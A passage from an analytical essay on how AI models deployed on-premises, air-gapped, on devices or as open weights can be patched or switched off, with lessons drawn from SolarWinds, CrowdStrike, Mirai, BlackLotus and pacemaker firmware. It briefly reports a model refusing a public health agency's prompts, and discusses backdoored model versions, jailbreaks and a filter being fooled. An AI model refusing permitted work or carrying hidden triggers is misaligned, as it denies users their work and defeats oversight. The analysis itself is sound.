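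The dates suggest that some delay in updates is normal. On 28 August, the laboratory described o3 as OpenAI's latest reasoning model, three weeks after OpenAI publicly released o3's successor, GPT-5. Getting new features a few weeks late matters little to a physicist, but the same delay would matter more for a fix to a serious flaw, although a laboratory could presumably prioritize an urgent fix.

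Venado may be a reasonable place for the model even if the machine is hard to patch, because a vetted laboratory keeps outsiders from using it. This protection depends on the laboratory continuing to control who uses the machine and what leaves it. It does little about errors that honest users miss, such as a subtle mistake in an analysis of diagnostic data. The Pentagon's copies of Claude, which Anthropic cannot alter after deployment, raise the same problem.

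### Phones, vehicles and robots

Devices are usually easier to update than air-gapped sites, but their makers have far less control over who can physically access the model. Android phones have a component, SafetyCore, that checks pictures for nudity so that an app can blur them and warn the user. It checks the pictures on the phone, without sending them to Google. Google distributes SafetyCore through its app store, so it can replace the image-checking model on any phone that is online and still compatible with the update.

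In *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine extracted that model from the phone and manipulated it to get pictures past the check. Anyone who copies a filter this way can study it for as long as they like, without the monitoring a hosted service would apply. Google could send out an improved model the following week, but attackers could extract that one the same way.

This case is mild because SafetyCore's model only recognises a type of image. An attacker who defeats it mostly disables a warning. The consequences would be worse if the phone held a general language model that could give dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon. OpenAI's smaller downloadable model shows that capable models can now fit on personal devices.

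A device can get a fix only if it is switched on and can reach a network, and if its maker is still in business and still supports it. Its owner may also have to approve the update. A maker can expect most phones to meet these conditions within days or weeks, but some will sit unused for a year and then come back into use with the unpatched AI model.

For vehicles and robots, the maker also has to choose a safe moment to update the model. An update to the model that steers a car, for example, has to wait until the car has parked. Ending access is harder still. A company can switch off a chatbot mid-reply, but a delivery robot that loses its model halfway across a road is a hazard. The device needs a simpler system that can bring it to a safe stop, and the maker has to install that system before selling the device, even if it will have a permanent connection.

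Providers can still manage some models that run at the edge. Google offers its on-premises system for factories and similar sites as well as data centres, and Sambi quotes the head of Samsung SDS, a Korean technology company, on using Gemini there to predict when machines will need maintenance. A factory that buys the connected version gets quick local answers while Google manages the software. The difficult cases are devices with no link to the provider and no trained operator nearby, such as a cheap robot whose maker has gone bankrupt.

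### Weights that anyone can download

Moore (2026), in *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*, reports that Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, in the same week that it began offering Claude in AI Factories. AWS staff can access every copy of Claude in an AI Factory, but not a copy of Ergo on somebody else's computer.

Publication is irreversible because everyone who already has the file can keep running it, copy it or pass it on. Amazon can remove the file from its own website and ask other sites to do the same, but this stops only new downloads from those sites. A licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against a company with a known address, but it is of little use against an anonymous person in another country.

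If Amazon published a corrected version of Ergo, the new file could not replace the old one. Other people may also have retrained the old version and published the results. These retrained versions can carry the original flaw, and Amazon's new file would not fix them.

How much this matters depends on who suffers from the flaw. Suppose 95% of the people running a published model install a correction within a month. If the flaw lets criminals break into the servers of people who run the model, the correction has protected 95% of the potential victims, and the typical exposure time is a fair measure of the danger. If the flaw is that the model helps people build weapons, the correction does little good, because anyone who wants that help will look for an old copy. The danger then depends on the longest exposure time, which has no upper limit for published weights.

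Many people use downloadable models through a company that hosts them. If that company uses a host's usual powers, its customers may be about as well protected as those of any other hosted service. Outside researchers can also examine a published model and repair faults that its developer has missed or ignored. Cornelißen concludes that a customer that must be able to continue without its vendor needs open models. These are good reasons to publish some models, but none of them lets the developer recall a dangerous one.

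Hosting a model before deciding whether to publish its weights keeps both options open. The developer can see what people do with the model and still publish the weights a year later, whereas once the weights are published, it can no longer offer the model only as a hosted service. The drawback is that users who want the weights have to wait longer for them.

### The deployments compared

The table shows what the provider can see, change and stop in each case. "Not public" means the organisations involved have not described the arrangement in their announcements or product documents.

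| Deployment and example | Who operates the machines | Whether the provider sees use | How a fix gets in | How long it takes | Whether the provider can end access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected on-premises: Claude in AWS AI Factories | AWS, in the customer's building | Anthropic does not; AWS says its staff cannot read prompts or answers | AWS installs it, using the management link | No published limit | Probably, through AWS; what happens if the customer cuts the link is not public |
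| Connected sovereign or government cloud: Claude in AWS GovCloud | AWS | AWS can keep some Bedrock traffic for automated checks and does not share it with developers | AWS adds the new version to its service | No published limit | Yes, through AWS |
| Air-gapped: Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Infrastructure Operators at the site | No, unless the customer reports it | Staff carry it in on a portable drive and install it | Minor versions: 60 days, at most 120; patches: as soon as possible; weights and filters: no stated schedule | Not remotely; the software keeps working after support ends |
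| Classified network: o3 on Venado | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Edge device: SafetyCore on Android phones | The phone's owner | Google does not receive the pictures | Google sends it through its app store | Usually days or weeks; never, for some phones | Only on phones that still accept Google's updates |
| Downloadable weights: Ergo | Anyone with a copy | Only where Amazon itself hosts the model | Each user has to choose to install it | No upper limit | No |

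## The dispute over whether vendors should be able to change or switch off a customer's model

AWS can probably end a customer's use of Claude in an AI Factory, whereas Google has no way to switch off Gemini at an air-gapped site. A regulator might see Google's lack of control as a safety gap, but the customer may be paying for that independence.

The main argument for vendor control is that it protects people outside the contract. A bank has good reason to fix a bug that exposes its own files, but if somebody at the bank is using the model to write malware, the victims are elsewhere and never agreed to wait for the bank to install a fix. A vendor with access to every copy can protect them as soon as it has one. The vendor also receives reports from all its customers, so it will often learn of a flaw before any one of them does. And if the customer is the one misusing the model, a fix that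 needs the customer's consent is useless.

Customers want to keep running the system they tested. If a vendor replaces the weights overnight, months of test results describe a model that is no longer running. A remote shutdown is worse because it stops the work at a time the customer did not choose. The customer has to trust the vendor's present managers, whoever replaces them, and any government that can give the vendor orders. Anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems may gain the same power.

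Vendors argue largely that they need to be able to fix a model, while customers mostly fear losing access to it, so the two sides are sometimes arguing about different things. The U.S. government took both sides in 2026. In March it excluded Anthropic from defence work, partly because the company might switch off Claude, and in June it ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models.

### The Pentagon's fear of an "operational veto"

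The Department of War began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Throughout, Anthropic's usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment on its GenAI.mil platform, the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

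On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, made the technical argument in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt the department had crossed its red lines. He called this an "operational veto". He also warned that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

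The worry has some merit even if Anthropic means well. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work that night, and cannot test a supplier's goodwill. The government also pointed to three incidents. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in one operation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. And in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency.

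Anthropic and its partners dealt with the refusals, and the court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Still, this incident is the most relevant of the three to isolated copies, because a vendor that has already trained a model to refuse a task doesn't need a remote switch to stop the model from doing it.

### Anthropic's answer, and the route for a new version

In its appeal brief, Anthropic replied that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff cannot log in to department systems or see what users ask. The deployed model's weights do not change with use, so it cannot drift. The department may let security-cleared Anthropic engineers work on a deployed model under its supervision. Anthropic had also offered contract language giving up any operational veto. It argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms and kept its access.

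Anthropic also cannot introduce a new version on its own. It gives each replacement model to the department or one of the department's main contractors for testing. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests but does not run or supervise the tests. The department decides whether and when to put the new model into operational use.

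The government then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the risks of updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared a "poisoned" new version, one that Anthropic had secretly altered before delivery to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

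This argument is better than the first. Nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights, and a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger could pass thousands of ordinary test prompts. But the government offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate, and it did not claim to have found any tampering when it audited the Claude models already in use. The argument also applies to every company that sells the department a large language model. The government replied that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Yet it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

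### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the first law, a defence procurement statute, covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The department remained free to buy AI from another vendor.

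The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

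The majority judges had indicated their thinking at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Proof that Anthropic has no remote switch does little to address this concern, because a model that nobody can alter from outside may still behave unpredictably.

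The second designation therefore stands for now, and it keeps Anthropic out of the department's contracts and subcontracts. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticises the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

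### The cost of having no switch

The facts that rebut the charge of remote sabotage also mean that Anthropic cannot repair the model remotely. If Anthropic discovered a jailbreak that made Claude Gov help an insider hide the theft of classified files, it could neither look for earlier uses nor block new ones. It could only warn the department and start work on a replacement model.

The government's second argument would probably make the wait longer. If the department believes Anthropic would most likely sabotage it through a new version, it has reason to distrust every safety patch, and the cautious choice is to keep the old model with its known flaw. A department already phasing out Claude has even less reason to spend weeks approving a replacement. Exposure time could therefore grow without anyone formally refusing a fix.

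The department can also switch Claude off itself, by removing it from its networks whenever it likes. But in early March, just after the department had declared Anthropic's products a risk to national security, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove them "as soon as practical" and allowed up to 180 days. A customer's power to switch off a model is worth less in an emergency if the customer has no replacement ready.

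The appeals court ruled against Anthropic even though Anthropic had no remote control over Claude Gov. Other vendors may conclude that they would gain little by giving up such control, but one ruling is limited evidence for that. It may be overturned on rehearing, and it followed an unusually bitter quarrel. A vendor on better terms with its customer might find that a static model is enough to resolve the customer's concern that the vendor will change the model or switch it off.

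### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three months after the designation, the government used the kind of control it had feared. By 12 June it knew that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards. That day the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what technology may go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw the two most advanced models it offered, Fable 5 and another hosted model. Anthropic restored both on 1 July, after building a filter against the bypass.

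The withdrawal shows how central control can improve safety. It closed off the suspected weakness for every user at once and gave Anthropic almost three weeks to build the filter while nobody could exploit the model. Anthropic could not have done the same for copies at air-gapped sites.

It is unclear whether the danger justified the shutdown. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, its customers lost its best models for 19 days to prevent something that an attacker could have done with other tools. The government had to decide quickly, based on a report and with the model already public for three days, and leaving a dangerous model running could have been much worse. But an organisation that has built its work around a model would want to know how strong the evidence must be before someone turns it off, and there was no agreed standard.

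Customers abroad had a further concern because the order came from a government that has no duty to them and that they cannot vote out. Running the model on local servers would not have helped if the vendor still controlled it. Cornelißen recommends open models to customers that must be able to carry on without their vendor. An open model would have kept running through June, but its users would have had to find or build any new filter themselves.

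### Updates that caused the harm

Whoever controls a vendor's update channel can change the software on every machine that trusts it. In 2020 attackers used this power against customers of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors computer networks. The U.S. government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The attackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to assemble new versions of Orion. Their malware waited for an assembly to begin and swapped in a source file containing a backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, so customers received a genuine update with the backdoor inside. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, checked for security tools that might detect it, and then contacted the attackers for instructions. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed a tainted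 version. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed customers' Windows computers by sending out a small file of new rules for detecting attacks. Its Falcon program, which used the rules, runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. The rules used a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory past the end of the input list and crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the file through.

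The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file from each machine by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

Some CrowdStrike customers had set Falcon to stay one or two versions behind the newest, so that others would discover any faults first. But that setting applied only to the program itself. CrowdStrike treated the rules as content and sent them to everyone at once. After the outage, it began releasing content files in stages and let customers control when to accept them.

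Filters for AI models are much like those rules. They are small, the vendor wants to send them out within hours of a new jailbreak, and they are easy to think of as less than a product change. A faulty filter is unlikely to crash a computer, but it could make a model refuse legitimate requests on the same morning at every hospital that uses it. Even a line of instructions can do harm that testing misses, as Anthropic found when a request for shorter messages made Claude Code perform worse.

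### Letting the customer install the fix

A middle option between full vendor control and none is for the vendor to supply a fix and the customer to decide when to install it. The customer tries the new version on a separate machine, gives it to a few users, then to everyone, and keeps the old version in case something goes wrong. Claude Gov and Google's air-gapped product both work roughly like this.

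Such a procedure would have limited the CrowdStrike outage to a few test machines, because the fault appeared as soon as a computer loaded the file. It would probably not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. Tainted updates started going out in March 2020, and nobody exposed the backdoor until December, when the security firm FireEye traced a breach of its own network to it. A customer that spent a month carefully testing each update would still have installed the backdoor.

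An air gap would have done more against SolarWinds, because the backdoor was of little use to the attackers unless it could contact them. It is less effective against poisoned weights, since a model with a hidden trigger could give bad advice or write a subtle flaw into a program without sending anything outside the building. Customer testing is therefore a good defence against a vendor's mistakes but a weaker one against a competent saboteur. To that extent the Pentagon's worry about poisoned versions is reasonable, although refusing all updates would leave it with every flaw in its current version.

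Letting customers decide when to install fixes causes delay. The vendor also has to tell customers enough about a flaw to persuade them to act, and that information can help attackers target those who have not yet installed the fix. A filter in front of the model leaves the weights alone, so the customer mainly needs to check that it does not block legitimate work, which might take a day or two. New weights may need months. To reduce the delay, a customer could agree in advance to install urgent filters within a few days while taking as long as it needs over new weights. It would still have to try each filter on a few machines first to avoid repeating CrowdStrike's mistake.

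The arrangement works only if the customer can test the model and wants it to be safe. A national laboratory can do the testing, but a small clinic with no technical staff probably cannot, and it would be safer with a vendor that installs fixes for it in stages. If the customer is the likely abuser, requiring its consent offers no protection, and the vendor has to decide before delivery whether to supply the model.

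The contract also has to settle what happens when a capable, well-meaning customer refuses a safety patch. The vendor could ask for written reasons and another precaution, such as giving fewer people access. It could end support, though the flawed model would keep running. Or it could supply the model under a licence that expires unless both sides renew it. A military customer is unlikely to accept a licence that might run out during an operation, so the expiry date would have to be far enough away to plan around. The customer would then have time to arrange a replacement, which a sudden order like the one in June does not allow. However, the vendor could still refuse to renew during a dispute, and it could not stop a model that turned out to be dangerous before the licence expired.

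## Firmware that could not be updated

Who should install a fix matters only if the machine can accept one. Makers of phones, cameras and computers have sold many products that could not accept a fix, or that might fail to start after installing it. The faulty part was often firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its components. Makers can rewrite most firmware if they have built a way to deliver the new version, but some is stored in read-only memory, whose contents the factory sets when it makes the chip.

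Some makers prevent changes to firmware for security. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that the first code an iPhone runs, the Boot ROM, contains Apple's public key. The phone uses the key to check the digital signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Nothing checks the Boot ROM itself, so an attacker who could rewrite it could make the phone accept any software. Apple therefore puts this code where nobody can alter it, so Apple cannot correct mistakes in it either.

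### The checkm8 flaw in iPhones

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a program that exploits one of those mistakes. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion described the flaw for CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The flaw affects iPhones from the 4S to the X, along with some iPads, Apple Watches, iPod Touches and Apple TVs. CERT/CC knew of no practical fix, and only switching to a device with an unaffected chip would guarantee protection.

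The flaw did much less harm than that might suggest. An attacker has to physically connect the phone to a computer and start it in a special recovery mode. Restarting the phone then undoes the attacker's changes to its software. The security company Malwarebytes had to clarify in its first report, *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019), that an attack on a particular phone is not permanent even though the flaw is.

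Much of the owner's data also stayed safe, because a separate processor, the Secure Enclave, kept attackers from reaching it without the PIN or fingerprint. Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (2019) quotes a summary of an interview with axi0mX, which concludes that checkm8 was unlikely to help people who steal or confiscate phones. (Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's limits on what software it will run.) The exploit mainly helped researchers and hobbyists working on their own devices.

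Apple could also still change the software around the flaw. According to checkra1n, a project that built a phone-unlocking tool on checkm8, a 2020 update stopped the Secure Enclave on some models from unlocking user data after the device started in recovery mode. Security engineers call this a compensating control, a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The project soon used a second flaw, in the Secure Enclave itself, to disable this protection on some of those models.

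Newer phones have a similar problem. In June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift published Usbliter8, which exploits the start-up code of the iPhone XS, XR and 11 and of some Apple Watches. SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* reports that this attack also needs physical access and does not directly expose user data, though the researchers warn that it opens new ways to attack the Secure Enclave. Apple replied that its newer chips are not affected, but this does not help people who own devices with the older ones. Those chips date from 2018 and 2019, about seven years before the flaw became public.

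### Mirai and the cameras that owners could not secure

Mirai, malware that spread in 2016, could infect devices without physical access. It searched the internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried to log in with a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords, according to *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from CISA, the U.S. government's cybersecurity agency. Mirai's operators then used the infected devices together, as a botnet, to flood websites with so much traffic that real visitors could not get through. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mirai had infected 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016 it helped to knock out Dyn, a company that other websites relied on to direct visitors to them, which disrupted Twitter and dozens of other sites.

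Mirai seemed easy to remove because it was stored only in a device's temporary memory. The owner could disconnect the device, restart it, change the password and reconnect it. An owner who reconnected it before changing the password could expect it to be reinfected quickly.

Many owners could not change the password that Mirai used to get into their devices. The security firm Flashpoint traced a large share of the attacking devices to parts made by XiongMai, a Chinese manufacturer. XiongMai had written one password into the firmware for a remote login service, and the devices lacked the tools to disable it. The settings page did not show this login, so an owner could choose a strong password there and still leave the device open to Mirai.

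XiongMai told reporters that it had issued a firmware fix in September 2015, 13 months before the attack on Dyn, and that hardware shipped since then was safe by default (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). Older devices were still vulnerable, and XiongMai promised to recall millions of them. HotHardware's *Chinese Manufacturer XiongMai Recalls Flawed IP Cameras That Were To Blame* describes the recalled products as ones that a firmware update could not fix. XiongMai sold its parts to other companies, which put their own brands on the finished cameras. This makes a recall hard to complete, because many owners would not have known that it concerned them. They also had little reason to check, since an infected camera could keep recording while it attacked someone else's website.

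Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, fared better when a descendant of Mirai attacked its routers in November 2016 through a flaw in a remote management service. The company could update the routers automatically, so it repaired them fairly quickly and with little effort from customers. Without automatic updates, it would have had to rely on customers to act.

### BlackLotus and the slow withdrawal of trust

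Microsoft has spent more than three years trying to withdraw a set of old boot managers, the programs that start Windows, even though Windows computers have a working update channel. On most modern PCs, a feature called Secure Boot checks a boot manager's signature before running it. The firmware keeps one list of certificates it trusts and another of certificates and files it must reject.

BlackLotus is malware that loads before Windows, which gives it control over how Windows starts. Ogbuanya (2024) explains in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers* that it gets past Secure Boot by replacing the PC's boot manager with an older one that has a known flaw. The firmware runs the old file because it is genuine Microsoft software with a valid signature and was not on the list of rejected files. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access first, so they would mostly use BlackLotus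 to keep control of a machine they can already access.

In May 2023 Microsoft began blocking the vulnerable boot managers, some by version number and others by adding them to the reject list. Microsoft then found several ways around the block. In April 2024 it offered a broader fix that would make PCs stop trusting the 2011 certificate used to sign all existing Windows boot managers and trust a 2023 certificate instead.

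That removes the vulnerable files, but it also affects everything else that depends on the old certificate. Existing recovery drives and installation disks no longer start the PC. Offices that start their PCs over a network have a worse problem. If the server switches to new files before a PC trusts the new certificate, that PC cannot start from it. The same happens if a PC drops the old certificate before the server switches.

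Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) therefore sets out four steps, which Windows allows only in order. The PC adds the new certificate to those it trusts, installs a new boot manager, rejects the old certificate, and stores a minimum version number in the firmware. Once the PC has rejected the old certificate, the owner cannot reverse that while Secure Boot is in use, even by wiping the disk, because the list of rejected certificates is in the firmware.

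The procedure also depends on firmware that other companies wrote. Some HP computers need new firmware before they can accept the change, and Microsoft has blocked the change on devices with certain Qualcomm chips. Some virtual machines failed to start after receiving it. Microsoft says it cannot test every combination of hardware and firmware, and asks organisations to test the change on at least one device of each type. The advice for devices that their makers no longer support is to buy newer ones.

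Because of these risks, Microsoft left the revocation off by default. It promised at least six months' notice before making it compulsory, and as of August 2026 it had not announced a date. A home PC with every monthly update installed may therefore still accept the boot managers that BlackLotus uses. Microsoft's caution is defensible, because BlackLotus needs an attacker who already has access to the machine, while a faulty revocation could stop ordinary users' machines from starting, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did in 2024. But a known flaw has remained exploitable on many machines for years, even though a fix exists and Microsoft can deliver it.

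### How long devices stay vulnerable

The botnets of 2026 give some idea of how many insecure devices remain in use. In March, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had compromised more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts some of their attacks at about 30 terabits per second. Mirai's 2016 attack on the KrebsOnSecurity website, then one of the largest on record, was about a fiftieth as large.

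The three million figure counts infected devices, so it leaves out vulnerable devices that no attacker had reached and may include some that were infected through a weak password rather than a missing patch. It is also hard to compare with Mirai's 600,000, which was the peak size of one botnet. Even so, ten years after Mirai, criminals could still find millions of poorly protected devices of much the same kind.

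One of the four botnets, Kimwolf, could also infect devices inside a home network, where owners might have thought them out of reach. A security firm published the flaw behind this in January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method. The authorities seized internet domains and servers that the criminals used to control the infected devices. The seizures did not repair the cameras and routers, so the next botnet may take over the same devices if their owners do nothing.

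A flaw in read-only memory exposes users for as long as the device stays in use. A phone with the checkm8 flaw remains vulnerable until somebody throws it away, so selling it second-hand exposes the next owner too.

### Design lessons from firmware

A maker should keep the part that nobody can change as small as possible, because every feature in it could contain a permanent flaw. Apple's Boot ROM mainly checks and loads the next program, but it must also accept a USB connection so that people can restore a broken phone, and the checkm8 and Usbliter8 attacks both work over USB. A robot that runs an AI model could likewise have a small fixed program that checks and loads everything else, with the weights, filters and instructions in memory that the maker can rewrite. A toy maker that saved money by putting the weights in read-only memory would have to recall the toys to change even one of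 the model's refusals.

The device should then accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, or attackers could use the update route to install their own code. A signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. SolarWinds signed a program that contained a backdoor, and BlackLotus relies on vulnerable boot managers that Microsoft signed.

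For that reason a device also needs rollback protection, which stops it from returning to a vulnerable version. In Microsoft's scheme, the firmware stores a number, and a boot manager does not run if its own number is lower. When Microsoft fixes a serious flaw, it raises both numbers in the same monthly update. Old boot managers still have valid signatures but no longer run on an updated PC.

Rollback protection can prevent customers from returning to an older version when they have a good reason to. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, and a customer whose new model performs badly may need to do the same. Microsoft sensibly plans to raise the version number only for significant security fixes. An AI vendor could go further by pairing the older weights with the new filter and giving the pair a higher number, so that the customer could return to the familiar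 model without reopening the security hole.

A recovery route is necessary because some updates will fail. Microsoft supplies a USB repair program for PCs that will not start because someone has reset their Secure Boot settings. It also tells users to make a new recovery drive before they reject the old certificate, since existing recovery drives will stop working. Its general recovery procedure involves temporarily switching Secure Boot off, which leaves the PC open to the malware that the update was meant to stop. An AI customer that keeps last year's model as a backup faces the same problem, because the backup probably still has last year's flaws. The customer should patch and test the backup along with the main copy, or at least restrict who can use it.

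Finally, the maker should say how long it will supply updates, as the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require for many products, so that buyers can compare that period with how long they expect to keep the device. The maker also has to keep the update channel working throughout the promised period. Windows Update relies on certificates that expire in May and June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Most PCs will get new ones through ordinary monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need attention from IT staff. TechSpot warns that PCs that miss the change will stop receiving security updates (*Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates*, 2026). An expired Secure Boot certificate has a milder effect: the PC still starts but may miss later protections, according to WindowsForum's *How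 to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows* (2026). A server that spends three years on an isolated network could easily miss a change of certificates, and its staff might find out only when the server rejects an urgent patch.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

A flaw in a model on an isolated server or a cheap robot resembles the flaw in an iPhone X's Boot ROM, because it stays in place while more people learn to exploit it. No one can repair the Boot ROM, but model weights are normally an ordinary file that somebody with access can overwrite without changing the hardware. The Pentagon can replace Claude Gov, for example, and a ministry can replace its air-gapped copy of Gemini. These deployments are closer to the Windows PCs, where a fix exists and the hard part is installing it on each machine without breaking anything.

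Finding and checking a fix is harder for a model than for firmware. The checkm8 flaw was a specific error in how the code handled memory. An engineer who knows where such an error is can correct it in the next chip and confirm that the exploit no longer works. A flaw in a model's weights has no such location, and a retrained model might refuse the reported prompt but answer a slightly different one. Even if testers find no working jailbreak, they cannot prove that none is left.

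Most of what limited the harm from checkm8 is also missing for AI models. The attacker needed the phone in hand, and restarting it removed the attacker's changes. Any user of a model can type a jailbreak prompt, and restarting the model does not stop the prompt from working again.

The Secure Enclave is a more useful precedent, because it protected people's data even when an attacker controlled the rest of the phone. Similarly, a hospital could run its model behind a separate program that controls which patient records each member of staff may open. Jailbreaking the model would then not let an employee open records they aren't allowed to see. This works for records and tools outside the model, but it does little about dangerous knowledge in the weights if the user has an unprotected copy, because they can run the model without the separate program. The surest protection in that case is to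 keep the knowledge out of the model.

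## Medical devices and the duty to plan for updates

XiongMai could sell cameras without first showing anyone that it could repair them. A company that sells pacemakers in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a medical device off the market. Since 2023, the makers of most new devices with software and a data connection have also had to give the FDA a plan for fixing security flaws after the sale.

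The FDA took about ten years to reach that point. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviewed the 18 security notices the agency issued between June 2013 and January 2025. The first already asked makers to avoid fixed passwords and to supply patches promptly. The FDA added guidance in 2014 and 2016, but only as recommendations. According to Menon, the agency had no reports of injuries or deaths from any of the 18 problems. But some attacks might have gone unnoticed. On one GE Healthcare monitoring system, for example, a hospital could have mistaken an attack for normal network traffic.

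### Updating a pacemaker inside a patient

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to the heart to keep it from beating too slowly, and doctors can adjust many models by radio. In 2016 the security firm MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters publicised flaws in St. Jude Medical's devices as part of a bet that the company's shares would fall, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. The flaws might have allowed an attacker to reprogram a patient's pacemaker.

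Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and recalled about 465,000 pacemakers that August, as Mezher (2017) reported in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. The pacemakers stayed in the patients and Abbott offered new firmware for them, so the word "recall" is misleading. The new firmware makes the pacemaker check that any equipment trying to communicate with it is authorised. Nextgov's *FDA alerts on pacemaker recall for cyber flaw* (2017) quotes an outside expert who called it the first such recall of an implanted device.

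Patients had to go to a clinic for the update. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) describes the procedure, in which a doctor holds a wand over the implant for about three minutes while the new firmware loads. Meanwhile the implant works in a backup mode that paces the heart at 67 beats a minute. Abbott later offered similar firmware for its implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. A defibrillator cannot deliver a shock while the firmware loads, so the doctor's equipment does not offer the update if the patient's heart is beating unusually fast.

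The update itself carried a small risk. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's estimates, which came from earlier firmware updates. The update would fail to finish on 0.161% of devices, which would go back to their old firmware. Another 0.023% would lose their settings, and 0.003% would stop working altogether. If all 465,000 patients had accepted the update, about 750 would have needed a second attempt, and about 14 would have had a pacemaker that stopped working.

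No one was known to have used the flaw against a patient, so the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers and told doctors and patients to discuss the update at their next scheduled visit rather than arrange an urgent one. A brief pacemaker failure would be unpleasant for some people, but others depend on the device to keep their heart beating. Fornell (2017) reports that the FDA advised extra care with these patients, such as updating their pacemakers where staff could pace the heart by other means.

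The results were better than the estimates. By November 2019 doctors had installed about 406,000 updates in Abbott pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide. Complications followed roughly 130 of them (0.032%), mostly discomfort while the device was in backup mode. About 16 patients needed further surgery. Some of them had defibrillators with an existing hardware fault that could leave the device stuck in backup mode after the update.

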